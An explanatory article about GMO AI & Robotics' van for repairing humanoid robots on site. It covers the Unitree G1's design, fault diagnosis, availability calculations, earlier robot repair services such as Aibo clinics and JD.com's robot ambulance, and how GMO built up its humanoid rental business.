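# Japan's robot ambulance: GMO's vehicle for repairing humanoid robots on site

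## What was unveiled, and what a reader needs to know about humanoid robots

The Humanoid Ambulance is a Japanese van for repairing humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso, arms and usually legs, and are designed to work in places made for people. GMO AI & Robotics Corporation (GMO AIR), a GMO Internet Group company that rents, sells and services robots, announced the van on 8 September 2026 and planned to put it into service by the end of the month (Darth Sahara, 2026, *В Японии появилась первая «скорая помощь» для человекоподобных роботов*). When one of GMO AIR's humanoids breaks down at a customer's site, engineers drive there with tools, spare parts and a working robot to replace the broken one if they cannot repair it on the spot.

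The driver and the engineers are people, though some press coverage could easily suggest otherwise. The text accompanying the picture in *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the van travelling with "a humanoid robot engineer from GMO on board", and Darth Sahara's Russian report describes an "engineer-humanoid" being sent out. Both phrases almost certainly come from the job title of an engineer who works on humanoid robots. Euronews' *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026) lists engineers separately from the replacement humanoids on board, and PCWPlus' *Japánban kifejlesztettek egy mentőautót, ami emberek megmentése helyett robotokat javít meg* quotes Shota Takizawa, a GMO AIR engineer.

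Reports also differ on whether the van is a first for Japan or for the world. GMO AIR, citing its own web search, claims only that it is Japan's first vehicle designed specially to repair humanoids. Riccio (2026), in *In Giappone arriva la prima ambulanza robot per umanoidi guasti*, calls it the first service of its kind in the world but gives no evidence.

### The body

GMO AIR mostly works with the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. In *GMO AI & Robotics Becomes an Authorized Distributor in Japan* (2026), the company argues that customers can bring in humanoids without rebuilding much, because doors, stairs, desks and vehicles already suit a human body. The G1 fits that argument only in part, since it is as tall as a child of eight or nine and an arm of the standard version can hold about 2 kg.

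Press reports usually describe the G1 as 132 cm tall, weighing 35 kg and priced at about $16,000 in 2025. Unitree lists the same height and a weight of about 35 kg with the battery, though Unitree (2025) rounded the height to 130 cm in an April brochure. The robot folds down to 69 cm, which makes a broken one easier to move. An earlier copy of Unitree's product page showed "from $16K", but the current one starts at $13,500 before tax and shipping. That price is for the standard G1, which does not support customers' own programming, or what Unitree calls "secondary development". Customers who want to program the robot need the G1 EDU, which Unitree prices only on request. A company that plans to program a G1 for its own customers therefore probably pays more than the advertised price. The standard robot has an 8-month warranty, and the EDU has an 18-month warranty.

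A humanoid robot's many joints matter for repair because each one makes the robot more useful but is also another part that can break. Engineers count "degrees of freedom", the number of separate directions in which motors can turn the body's parts. The standard G1 has 23: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The EDU version can have up to 43, with two more at the waist, two more in each wrist and seven in each hand. The optional hand has three fingers, with three powered joints in the thumb and two in each of the others.

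Each joint is driven by an actuator, a compact unit of motor, gears and electronics. The motor spins fast but with little force, and the gears convert this into slower, stronger movement. The G1 uses permanent-magnet synchronous motors, with crossed roller bearings, which take load from several directions at once, supporting the output side. Every joint also has two encoders, sensors that measure angle. In designs of this kind, one encoder usually sits on the motor and the other on the output side of the gears, so the electronics can compare the motor's movement with the limb's. The wiring runs through the hollow middle of the joints, which keeps cables from snagging on things like door handles, but a technician who suspects a damaged cable may have to open the joint to reach it.

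The leg joints carry the heaviest loads. Unitree gives the knee a maximum torque (turning force) of 90 newton-metres in the standard version and 120 in the EDU; 90 newton-metres is roughly the pull of a 9 kg weight at the end of a one-metre bar. If the 35 kg robot crouches on one leg, with the knee 20 cm in front of the line along which its weight presses on the floor, holding still takes about 35 × 9.8 × 0.2, or 69 newton-metres. That is about three quarters of the standard knee's limit, and a stumble adds to the load within a fraction of a second. Unitree tells users to keep a safe distance from the robot, and a faulty leg can jerk, which is one more reason to leave a broken robot to trained people.

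The G1 runs for about two hours on a removable 9,000 milliamp-hour lithium battery. Recharging takes nearly two hours with the 5-amp charger, so a robot working a long shift needs spare batteries. It senses its surroundings with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its picture, and a 3D LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. It also has four microphones, a speaker, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An eight-core processor does the basic computing, and EDU buyers can add a stronger module for heavier work such as image recognition.

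### How people control it

Many times a second, whatever the robot is doing, its computer reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body, calculates where each joint should be next, and sends commands to the motors. Control methods differ in where those commands come from.

The simplest source is a person. Every G1 comes with a hand-held controller that an operator can use to make the robot walk, turn or stop. In more elaborate set-ups, the operator wears a headset or motion sensors and the robot's arms copy the operator's arms. Nobody can steer twelve leg joints by hand fast enough to keep a two-legged robot upright, so the operator chooses the direction and software on the robot controls its balance.

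Programmed motions let a robot act without an operator controlling it. A developer stores a sequence of joint positions with timings, say for a bow or a wave, and the robot plays it back. GMO AIR built its first rental offer around such programs. In *GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事、最新型ヒューマノイドロボットの人材派遣型サービスを提供開始* (2025), the company distinguished its service from ordinary rental by installing motions to suit each customer. Playback is dependable as long as the surroundings stay the same, but a robot programmed to pick up a box will miss it if someone moves the box ten centimetres.

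For walking, running and recovering from a push, developers now mostly rely on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They build a virtual robot with the same masses, joint limits and motor strengths as the real one, and run thousands of copies at once in simulation. A neural network issues the joint commands. After each attempt, the training program computes a score, which is higher for staying upright and moving at the right speed and lower for falling or wasting energy. It then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because no simulation matches the real machine exactly, developers also randomly vary the simulated floor friction, body weight and motor strength. A network that copes with these variations is more likely to work on the real robot. Developers then copy the finished network onto the robot.

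GMO AIR reports using reinforcement learning to develop motions for the G1. Recordings of people can guide this training, with motions scoring higher when they resemble the recording. GMO AIR announced a project of this general type in *GMO AI&ロボティクス商事、世界初・完全自律走行で駅伝日本一の走りをヒューマノイドロボットに再現* (2026), saying it would use running data from the group's championship athletics team to make a humanoid run without an operator.

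On a working robot, these methods are layered and may come from different companies. In March 2026, ZEALS (2026), a Tokyo software company, used its own operating system to direct a Unitree G1 through the University of Tsukuba Hospital for three days, testing autonomous walking, obstacle avoidance, spoken guidance and deliveries. If such a robot stops in a corridor, its user may not know which company to call.

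### Where a fault can lie

Riccio's example of a breakdown is a G1 stranded in a corridor because a hip actuator no longer responds to commands. An engineer cannot identify the fault from that description alone.

The cause may be a hardware fault, such as a burnt-out motor, a stripped gear, a cable that has chafed through inside the joint, or a failed circuit board. Hardware faults can also be minor. Robotics 24/7's *Omakase Robotics completes Japan’s first humanoid PoC at University of Tsukuba Hospital* reports that the robot's speakers briefly lost power during the Tsukuba trial, but the robot still completed every planned test.

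The fault may also be in the software rather than the motor. A program may have crashed, an update may have changed a setting, or the control network may have produced a useless command because the situation was too unlike anything in its training.

The third and least familiar possibility is a calibration error. An encoder measures an angle relative to a stored zero point. If a knock shifts the parts, or someone replaces an actuator without resetting the zero, the angle readings will be wrong even though every component works. On a 60 cm leg, a three-degree error at the hip puts the foot about 3 cm from where the software places it, which is enough to make the robot stumble. Cameras also need calibrating so that the software can convert a position in the image into a position for the hand.

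These causes can look the same from outside. A robot that limps may have a worn gear, a bad update or a shifted zero point. One problem can also lead to another. Training in simulation assumes motors of roughly a certain strength, so when one motor weakens, the walking software can begin to fail even though its code hasn't changed. The engineer therefore usually starts by reading the robot's logs (its stored record of temperatures, currents, angles and error codes) over the network, if the robot still has a connection, and only then decides whether to travel.

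Engineers can fix software remotely more often than hardware or calibration. The G1 accepts updates over the air, so they can restart a program, restore an older version or send a corrected one. If the robot will not start or cannot get online, someone has to go and plug in a cable. Broken hardware always has to be repaired in person, either on site or in a workshop. An engineer can correct a known calibration offset remotely, but someone must be there if the joint needs holding against a reference mark while the software stores a new zero. A visit is sensible after any fall, because a cracked part may not show up in the data.

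A repair van's usefulness depends heavily on how often robots need repairs on site. Riccio asserts that most humanoid faults today are software faults that can be fixed remotely. If that is right, the van would handle only a small share of breakdowns. But Riccio cites no count of faults, and the claim doesn't address how long each kind keeps a robot out of work. A customer loses more working time when one broken hip disables a robot for weeks than when ten programs crash and an engineer restarts them within minutes.

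### Downtime and availability

That comparison needs three terms. *Downtime* is the time a robot is out of work because it is broken or away for repair. It includes much more than the repair: somebody has to notice the fault, find the cause, wait for a part or a courier, and test the robot afterwards. Changing a flat battery does not count. *Mean time between failures*, or MTBF, is the average time a machine works from the end of one repair to the next breakdown. *Availability* is the share of time in which the machine can work:

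availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean downtime)

Suppose a café's coffee machine works for 90 days on average before it fails, and the owner then posts it to the manufacturer and gets it back after 10 days. Its availability, the share of time it works, is 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90 per cent. If a local technician comes and fixes it within a day instead, the machine fails as often as before, but its availability rises to 90 ÷ 91, or almost 99 per cent. To match that while still using the post, the owner would need a machine that ran for 900 days between failures. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so cutting the downtime to a tenth raises it as much as making the machine ten times as reliable, and is often far easier.

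If failures come at random and at a steady rate, only about 37 per cent of machines with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 90 days will run that long without failing, and some will break in the first week. A chain with ten of them should expect a breakdown about every nine days. An MTBF is also only as reliable as the failure record it is based on, and that record is short for a new type of machine with few units in use, each doing different work.

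A spare changes the calculation in another way. If the technician brings a second coffee machine and leaves it at the café, the café can serve coffee again within minutes, even if the broken machine then spends a month in the workshop. The spare improves the availability of coffee, which is what the café's customers pay for, without improving the availability of the broken machine.

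## Before 2026: how broken robots were repaired

Technicians travelled to customers to repair robots long before anyone sold a humanoid. General Motors began using the first industrial robot, an arm called Unimate, in 1961, and on-site repair, known as field service, became a normal part of the factory robot business.

### Factory robots

Under a typical service contract, the customer pays a yearly fee to the robot's maker or to a specialist firm. A technician inspects the robot at set intervals and replaces grease, cables and backup batteries before they fail. If the robot stops, the firm promises to send someone within an agreed time. Repairs often begin by telephone, because the technician can use the alarm code shown on the robot's controller to decide which parts to bring. After changing a motor, the technician recalibrates the joint and runs the arm slowly through its program.

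Fixed machines suit this arrangement well. An arm bolted to the floor repeats the same movement thousands of times a day, so its gears wear at a fairly predictable rate and the technician can change them during a planned stop. Nobody has to find or move the arm. When it fails, its surroundings have probably not changed since it last worked, which rules out many possible causes.

Standardisation also makes spare parts cheaper to keep nearby. If 100 identical robots in one region each burn out a certain motor at random, once in ten years on average, they need about ten motors a year. If new stock takes four weeks to arrive, a local store with two spare motors will meet demand in about 96 per cent of four-week periods. If the 100 robots are instead ten different models with ten different motors, the store needs ten spares, one of each, for about the same protection. A customer with only one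 robot who wants a spare at hand may keep that motor on a shelf for a decade.

Service companies have extended on-site repair to mobile machines. One is the Chinese company Pingyun Xiaojiang, whose chairman, Zhang Yeqing, described its business in a June 2026 speech printed in *助力具身智能产业化落地 平云小匠分享一站式服务解决方案* (2026). The company began in 2017 as an offshoot of GRG Banking, which already had engineers across China maintaining cash machines and railway equipment. It now sends out engineers for manufacturers that have no national repair team. Zhang said it had serviced more than 8,000 factory and warehouse vehicles and over 10,000 service robots in places such as hotels and hospitals, but only a little over 200 humanoids and robot dogs.

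Zhang said humanoids were harder to maintain because they have to cope with changing places, complicated tasks and people, while older delivery robots and warehouse vehicles mostly work in fairly standardised surroundings. That is plausible, but Zhang was selling a service and gave no repair times or failure counts to support the comparison. With about 200 machines of two very different kinds, the company could hardly have collected the wear records that make factory maintenance predictable.

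### Aibo and the missing parts

Sony's robot dog Aibo brought walking robots into homes, which had no maintenance staff or factory-style service contracts. Sony built an estimated 150,000 of them from 1999 to 2006, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Electronic Design's *Aibo robot dog owners seek repair services* (2015). Owners sent broken dogs to Sony's own repair service, the Aibo Clinic. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that Sony closed the clinic in March 2014, about eight years after discontinuing Aibo. By then the clinic had run out of spare parts.

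Many owners then turned to A-Fun, which former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu had founded in Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, to repair devices that Sony no longer serviced. The former Sony engineers who worked there knew how to repair Aibos but had no supply of new parts, so they took genuine parts from dead Aibos that owners donated. The company also arranged Buddhist funerals for the robot dogs. *Japanese hold funerals for robot dogs, after Sony lets them die* (Griffin, 2015) reported one funeral for 19 of them.

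In early 2015, A-Fun had dozens of Aibos in its workshop and more than 180 on a waiting list. A repair could take weeks or months while the engineers looked for a part. The Robot Report retold the case of Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old owner whose Aibo had stopped moving after about eight years. A-Fun got it working again in two months, and Mori was delighted. Two months may be bearable when the robot is a pet, but a business that rents one out by the day would lose two months of income.

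Donated parts are also as old as the parts they replace, so a gear from a donated dog may already have years of wear. The supply depends on owners giving up their robots. Sony's launch of a new aibo in January 2018 prompted more people to seek repairs or donate old units, The Jakarta Post reported, but Sony did not resume repairing the old models.

A repair van would have done little for an Aibo owner after 2014, because parts were unavailable. Humanoid owners could face the same problem if a manufacturer drops their model. Sony has so far handled the newer aibo differently. In July 2026 it announced that it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out but would keep providing parts and repairs, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026).

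### Sending humanoids back

Parts for early humanoids were usually kept at the manufacturer, far from the buyer. In *买一台机器人，维保再无后顾之忧* (Zhang Jiaxing, 2026), Jin Lei, a robot repair engineer at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, explains that customers who had bought a Unitree robot through JD.com used to have to send it back to the maker's headquarters in Hangzhou, and that packing and transporting it was a nuisance. A customer in Japan would also have had to deal with customs and with carriers' restrictions on large lithium batteries. The robot could be away for weeks for a repair that might take an afternoon, such as replacing a motor.

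Beijing Youth Daily's *“机器人救护车”为智能产业补上关键一环* (2026), a comment article, reports that companies across the industry usually send broken robots back to the factory, which means long waits and costly stoppages. It adds that parts from different brands are incompatible and few independent firms can do the repairs, which made some companies hesitate to buy robots in large numbers. The article gives no figures for the waits or costs. The incompatibility is the same as the ten-motor problem, and humanoid makers have made it worse by releasing so many models in a short time.

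A warranty determines who pays for a repair, but it doesn't limit the work lost in the meantime unless it also promises a repair time or a loan robot. Kuai Keji's *给机器人看病也成了一门生意！人形机器人陆续出保* (2026) reports that the first humanoids sold in 2025 began to pass out of warranty in the second half of 2026. That fits Unitree's 18-month warranty on the G1 EDU, which would expire in July 2026 for a robot bought in January 2025. It fits the standard G1 less well, because if the 8-month warranty that Unitree lists today also applied then, a robot bought in January 2025 lost its cover that September, and its owner had to pay for any repair after that.

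Some of those owners could go to independent repairers, though the trade was tiny. Xie Jing, the subject of 每日经济新闻's *当一位30岁家电维修师傅，开始修人形机器人* (2026), repaired household appliances and then robot vacuum cleaners before buying a Unitree robot dog in 2024 to take apart and study. Xie received a first order for a robot-dog repair in 2025, and by October 2026 had repaired just over ten dogs and two humanoids. Kuai Keji quotes a younger repairer in Hangzhou, a former lift mechanic surnamed Qi, who says that a skilled person repairs about 30 robots a month. Qi had learned the basics in roughly a month and could diagnose some robot-dog faults alone, so the 30 probably include many dogs. It is hard to estimate from these two accounts how many humanoids independent workshops were repairing.

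### Shops that sell and repair

Chinese cities meanwhile adopted the "4S" model from car dealers, which combines sales, spare parts, service and surveys (collecting customer feedback for the manufacturer). One such shop for robots, the Robot Mall, opened in Beijing on 8 August 2025. *Beijing Robot Mall Brings Humanoid Helpers to the Masses* (2025) reported that it stocked more than 100 robots from over 40 Chinese brands, including Unitree and Ubtech, at prices from 2,000 yuan (about $280) to several million yuan.

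The shop planned to offer repairs from the start. Two months before it opened, Asia Business Daily's *From Sales and Repairs to Feedback Collection* (2025) reported that it would replace parts and repair robots, and that about ten manufacturers had signed up. Wang Yifan, a store director, argued at the preview that robot companies could not get their machines into thousands of homes on their own. Food Manufacturing's *China Opens All-Service Robot Store* (2025) reported that many of these companies had no sales or marketing experience. Young companies like these are also unlikely to have repair branches around the country.

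By June 2026 the shop had more than 70 partner companies and had taken in more than 30 million yuan ($4.43 million), according to China Daily's *Beijing's robot 4S store showcases embodied AI in action*. The shop also leases robots, arranges finance and does custom development, so the number of robots it has repaired can't be worked out from that total. Others have copied the format. A "7S" shop in Wuhan has added solutions, showcase and skills training to the 4S format, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026).

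A customer in the same city as a repair shop can drive a robot there instead of shipping it a long distance, but someone still has to load the robot, which weighs 35 kg and cannot walk, into the car. By August 2026, JD.com had repair centres in eight regions where robots sold well, so a customer in western China could use the one in Xi'an. Jin told Zhang Jiaxing that engineers visited customers to fix small problems, while robots with program faults or parts that needed replacing went to a centre.

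### A robot ambulance in Beijing

JD.com used the ambulance idea and the name before GMO AIR did. On 15 April 2026 it launched a "robot ambulance" service in Beijing for humanoids, robot dogs and AI companion robots. The service's tasks include fault diagnosis, basic repairs, battery replacement and recharging, testing, cosmetic work and recycling (TechNode, 2026). JD.com advertised a "120" standard, named after China's ambulance number, which promised a response within one minute, an engineer on site within two hours and a finished repair the same day (CnTechPost, *JD.com launches 'robot ambulance' service to support booming humanoid market*, 2026). Beijing Youth Daily describes a service with the same response times, without naming its operator, but reports only that small faults are fixed the same day where possible.

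CnTechPost reports that JD.com had already helped damaged robots back onto the course during test runs for a humanoid half-marathon in Beijing. The company was also to support the race itself on 19 April, with more than 300 robots from 26 brands. A race is an easy place to run such a service because the organisers know when and where robots will fall. The two-hour promise is harder to keep across a city on an ordinary working day, and JD.com has not shown how often it does so.

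JD.com makes on-site repairs in ten Chinese cities but runs the ambulance only in Beijing, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*, from June 2026. On 27 June the company announced repair centres in Bedford in England and Duisburg in Germany, and ambulance visits in major cities in several countries, including France and the Netherlands (Yicai, 2026). The April reports had already described on-site repairs in Britain and Germany. The attraction for European customers, as for Japanese ones, is that they would no longer have to send robots back to China for most faults.

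Accounts of the size of this workforce differ widely. Gasgoo's June report mentions hundreds of trained robot repair engineers. IT之家's *京东在欧洲推出机器人维修服务，“救护车”上门服务覆盖英国、德国等地* (2026), drawing on JD.com's announcement, puts the number in the thousands. Jin told Zhang Jiaxing in August that "our professional team" would grow that year from a few dozen people to 100. Jin may have meant only the specialists who open up robots in the repair centres, while the larger figures may include delivery and appliance staff with some extra training. Whatever the reason, Jin's figure is probably the best guide to how many people could replace a humanoid's hip actuator.

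### Was GMO's vehicle a first?

GMO AIR unveiled its van 146 days after JD.com's launch. Two Indian outlets nevertheless called the van a world first on 16 September: Madhyamam (2026), in *Japan Unveils World's First Robot Ambulance for On Humanoid Repairs*, and Mathrubhumi (2026), in *World's First Robot Ambulance Unveiled in Japan by GMO Air*. That is wrong as a description of the service, because JD.com was already sending engineers to repair humanoids on site, under the same name, in the spring.

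GMO AIR's van could still be the first in the world made only for humanoids, though neither headline draws that distinction. GMO AIR says it designed the vehicle specially for humanoids, while JD.com's service also handles robot dogs and companion robots. The April reports say almost nothing about what JD.com's engineers drive. Beijing Youth Daily does describe a mobile workshop with tools, test equipment and engineers on board, but doesn't say whether it was built or fitted out specifically for humanoids.

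GMO AIR claims only to be the first in Japan, which fits the known precedents. Factory technicians and A-Fun repaired other kinds of robot. JD.com's ambulances were in China and Europe, and in June JD.com still listed the Asia-Pacific region among its future markets. But the evidence for GMO AIR's claim is thin, because the company's web search could easily have missed a robot importer or university laboratory that had quietly fitted out a van for its own machines.

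## 2024 to summer 2026: how GMO came to run humanoid robots at customers' sites

GMO Internet Group's main businesses are internet infrastructure, online security, advertising, finance and cryptocurrency. It moved into robot repair through its rental business. In April 2025 its subsidiary GMO AIR began renting out humanoids, sometimes for a single day, and a rental company loses money whenever a machine is broken. Over the next 14 months GMO AIR gained robot engineers, a parts shop, a laboratory and an agreement with Unitree, though it wanted most of these for selling and programming robots rather than repairing them.

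### A trading company for other makers' robots

According to FX News Group's *GMO Internet sets up GMO AI & Robotics Corporation* (2024), GMO's board decided on 17 June 2024 to set up GMO AIR, which started the next day. The company planned to buy robots and drones from makers in Japan and abroad and help customers use them. GMO's finance companies could add leases, loans and insurance, and its internet companies could add network connections, cloud computing and security. The plan mentioned maintenance only in a list of internet products.

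GMO AIR also wanted to collect data on how robots behave in use and pass it to their makers. A rental company is well placed to do this because it gets the same machines back from many different jobs. It could eventually use its records to make a decent estimate of the mean time between failures, which a customer with one robot can't do. However, FX News Group describes the planned data as covering behaviour and observations, and doesn't mention breakdowns.

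The plan also included "Labor as a Service," in which a customer pays for work instead of buying a robot. In June 2024 this was a distant aim that GMO intended to pursue through joint ventures with robot makers, but less than a year later it became the model for GMO AIR's first humanoid business.

### The dispatch service

GMO AIR launched its dispatch service on 3 April 2025. The service's Japanese name comes from temporary staffing, where an agency employs workers and sends them to clients. Unlike ordinary rental, the service included custom motions. GMO AIR also supplied the network equipment the robot needed and, where necessary, engineers to keep it running. It expected the robot industry to move from selling machines to supplying them this way.

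GMO first had in mind customers who wanted entertainment or publicity. It suggested that a humanoid could present products for online streamers, greet visitors in showrooms, give directions at concerts or help teach programming in schools. It left factory work, housework and help with care for later. Customers could choose a short plan starting at one day, a medium plan of a week to a month, or a long plan of a month or more, with terms on request.

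Gasgoo's *Japanese Firm GMO Starts Selling Unitree Humanoid Robots in Japan* gives a starting rental price of 100,000 yen a day for the G1, or roughly $600. At that rate, about 22 days of rental would bring in the $13,500 that Unitree charges for a standard G1. GMO AIR's costs are higher than that, partly because it has to pay its engineers. But if a G1 spent three weeks at a factory in China, GMO AIR could lose bookings worth nearly as much as a new standard robot, assuming customers had wanted it every day.

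The service also changed who has to deal with a breakdown. A company that buys a G1 bears the loss itself when the robot stops, but one that hires a G1 for a trade fair has paid for a robot that works on the day and will expect GMO AIR to act if it doesn't. GMO AIR promised engineers to support stable operation, but its launch announcement set no repair time and did not mention refunds or replacement robots.

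At a one-day event, an engineer can stay with the robot. Keeping an engineer there for a month is expensive, and doing so for a year would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to save labour. The longer the rentals, the more GMO AIR needs a way to send people only when something breaks.

GMO AI & Robotics (GMO AIR) was soon trying longer and more independent work. In *【国内初】GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事、AI による自動プログラミングで実装されたロボットの実証実験を日本科学未来館で開始* (2025), it announced a trial from 25 August 2025 at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. A talking robot would move freely among the exhibits and explain them in Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean. AI did about 80 per cent of the programming for the robot's application. GMO AIR had supplied the program, so it could hardly refer the museum to the robot's manufacturer if the program crashed.

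A few days later, GMO AIR offered G1s that could hold conversations using a system from PeopleX, a Tokyo company that makes AI for personnel departments (GMO AI & Robotics, *【国内初】GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事と PeopleX が協業し、ロボット人材派遣型サービスで AI 対話機能を備えた「G1」の派遣を開始*, 2025). As with the robot in the Tsukuba hospital trial, a fault could lie with any of several companies, but a customer who hired the robot from GMO AIR will presumably call GMO AIR.

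### Two more makes of robot

GMO AIR had mainly sent out G1s since April 2025, but in September it announced that it would also offer two other Chinese humanoids. EngineAI's PM01 would be available from January 2026, according to GMO AI & Robotics' *GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事、ロボット人材派遣型サービスに Engine AI 社が開発するヒューマノイドロボット「PM01」を追加* (2025). UBTECH's Walker E would follow in February, according to GMO AI & Robotics' *GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事、ロボット人材派遣型サービスに UBTECH 社が開発するヒューマノイドロボット「Walker E」を追加* (2025).

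| | Unitree G1 | EngineAI PM01 | UBTECH Walker E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 132 cm | 138 cm | 172 cm |
| Weight | about 35 kg | about 40 kg | not given |
| Degrees of freedom | 23 to 43 | 24 | 41 |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Running time | about 2 hours | about 2 hours | not given |
| Available for dispatch | April 2025 | January 2026 (planned) | February 2026 (planned) |

GMO AIR offered the PM01, which it credits with the first forward somersault by a humanoid, for events and research. It aimed the adult-sized Walker E more at factory work and technical trials. The larger range mostly makes a repair team's work harder, because each make needs its own stock of parts. The Walker E also has more joints than the PM01, and would have about 1.7 times as many joint failures if every joint were equally likely to fail.

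Software problems may be a little easier to handle. The PM01 works with ROS, a free set of robot programs that many engineers already know, so they can read its data with familiar tools. GMO AIR also included operator training and technical instruction with both robots. A trained customer can restart a program or describe a fault properly over the phone, which may save a visit.

GMO AIR gave three reasons why companies hesitated to use humanoids: they could not test an expensive robot before buying it, they had few people who could operate or program one, and they did not know how to connect it to their existing systems. The dispatch service addresses all three problems, but a company that hires a robot because its staff cannot program one probably cannot repair it either.

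### Engineers, parts and a place to work

On 15 December 2025 GMO AIR decided to buy all the shares in Various Robotics, a start-up founded that January by engineers experienced in developing humanoids. GMO AI & Robotics' *GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事に、先端ロボットソリューション開発を手掛ける Various Robotics がグループジョイン* (2025) gives no price. The two companies were already developing robot systems together. Various Robotics' industrial customers included farming and railway companies. It had also worked with a Japanese team in A2RL, a racing series for driverless cars. The team's car reached 250 km/h and won the second-tier Silver race on its first attempt.

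GMO AIR wanted the start-up's engineers to work on control software, object handling, autonomous movement and getting robots to use lifts. Its stated plans did not include repair, but people who have designed humanoids know what happens inside a joint and can tell a worn gear from a badly tuned controller more quickly than a team that has only operated finished robots. Of all the steps before 2026, this purchase probably did the most to improve GMO AIR's ability to diagnose faults.

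On 9 March 2026 GMO AI & Robotics opened GMO Humanoid.shop, which it presented as an online shop where customers could choose a robot and add hands, sensors, outer shells and software. *GMO AI＆ロボティクス商事、ロボット本体からハンド・センサー・外装まで"選んで組める"「GMO ヒューマノイド.shop」を提供開始* (2026) lists humanoids, four-legged robots and software in the launch range, but not parts, and says the company will add more robots and parts over time. It gives no prices.

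The shop sells parts that equip a robot for a particular job, so it is not a store of spares. Hands, sensors and shells do break when a robot falls, so contacts with their makers are useful. However, the announcement does not mention actuators, gears, cables or circuit boards, one of which would be needed to repair a failed hip joint.

The group then opened a laboratory at its headquarters in Shibuya, central Tokyo, on 7 April 2026. GMO Internet Group's *【日本初】GMO インターネットグループ、面積・メーカー数・機種ともに日本最大、人型ロボット「ヒューマノイド」専用の大規模研究開発拠点「GMO ヒューマノイド・ラボ 渋谷ショールーム」を開設* (2026) describes a space of about 1,260 square metres on the 11th floor of the Cerulean Tower. About half opened immediately, and the group planned to open the rest in October. Based on its own research, the group called the site Japan's largest laboratory dedicated to humanoids.

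The GMO Humanoid Lab opened with 10 humanoids of four types, all Chinese, according to Jiji Press' *GMO Opens R&D Base for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The group hoped eventually to have 100 robots and 100 engineers there. It planned to test the robots on tasks such as carrying loads and to lend them to companies thinking of using one. It was also considering European humanoids, which would add more kinds of parts to maintain.

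Three companies share the lab. The parent company's researchers try out new techniques from published papers. GMO AIR chooses and buys the robots, finds customers and works out what they need. Various Robotics, which had by then been renamed GMO Various Robotics, develops the technology and runs field trials. The published duties of the three companies don't include maintenance or repair, and the group did not mention a repair bay or a parts store.

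Even so, a room with several identical robots and a team of engineers makes a good workshop. If an engineer suspects an actuator, the quickest test is often to swap it with one from a working robot of the same model. The engineer can also run the same motion on a working robot and compare the currents and temperatures. Demonstration robots can also stand in for broken ones if the lab can spare them. The lab had 10 humanoids of four types, so only two or three of each on average.

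### The agreement with Unitree

Until June 2026 GMO AIR was mainly responsible for robots that it supplied for dispatch or trials. On 19 June it became an authorised distributor for Unitree in Japan, and so began selling robots as well. It offered buyers maintenance, help with running the robots, software development and installation (GMO AI & Robotics, 2026). The range included the G1, the larger H1 humanoid and two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2. Gasgoo reports that the purchase price depends on the specifications a company needs.

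When GMO AIR sells a robot instead of renting it out, it can charge the customer for repairs once the warranty has run out. If a rented robot breaks, GMO AIR has to pay for the work itself and may lose the rental income. A buyer who takes a maintenance contract also commits the company to more years of work. GMO AIR did not publish the terms of such contracts or say whether it would carry out Unitree's warranty repairs in Japan.

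Unitree looks likely to stay in business. It sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, and on 1 June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange's listing committee approved its application to go public. This is only some comfort to anyone who depends on its spare parts, because Sony, a far larger company, stopped repairing the original Aibo.

A more immediate worry is that Unitree may limit the repairs GMO AIR can do. Jun Yan, a former senior executive at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, argues in Asia Times that GMO AIR's technicians need training, spare parts and access to Unitree's software to keep any promise about response times. Without these, Yan writes, they may have to refer serious faults to China, while the Japanese customer holds GMO AIR responsible for the delay.

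GMO AIR mentions none of the three in its announcement of the agreement, so Yan's worry is unresolved. It probably matters most for faults in the robot's built-in software. GMO AIR can correct motions it programmed itself, and Various Robotics' engineers can presumably replace a motor if they have a spare, but neither company can be expected to rewrite Unitree's motor-control code.

Yan contrasts this arrangement with the one at Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid Digit. The logistics company GXO tested Digit in a US warehouse in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in 2024. By November 2025 the robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes there, according to Agility. Agility supplies the robots and the fleet-management software, and helps find faults. GMO AIR's customers can call a local company, but it did not design the robots.

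### The trial at Haneda Airport

GMO AIR's most demanding customer is JAL Ground Service, the Japan Airlines (JAL) subsidiary that tows aircraft, loads baggage and cargo, and does other work around parked planes. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced a trial of humanoids at Tokyo's Haneda Airport, to run from May 2026 until 2028. They called it the first at a Japanese airport. Airways reports that airports in Japan already use humanoid robots for security patrols and in shops, so the claim may hold only for ground handling.

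JAL wants to save labour in ground handling, which is short of workers. Jiji Press' *JAL to Test Humanoid Robots for Airport Ground Handling Work* (2026) puts the company's workforce there at about 4,000. Tomohiro Uchida, GMO AIR's president, applied his company's usual case for humanoids to the airport, which runs around the clock all year and can hardly close for rebuilding. The partners hope that humanoids will eventually load baggage, clean cabins and operate ground vehicles.

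They are starting with the much narrower job of moving cargo containers. A container travels to the aircraft on a dolly, a low trailer, held in place by levers. Workers release the levers, turn the container to face the right way and push it across. The freight newspaper Daily Cargo (2026) gives the timetable for teaching robots to do this. The robots were to practise working the levers from May 2026 and pushing containers of about 1.5 tonnes in the second half of the year. In 2027 GMO AIR would develop the turning movement and join the steps into a complete transfer. Trial operation would follow in the 2028 financial year, which starts in April.

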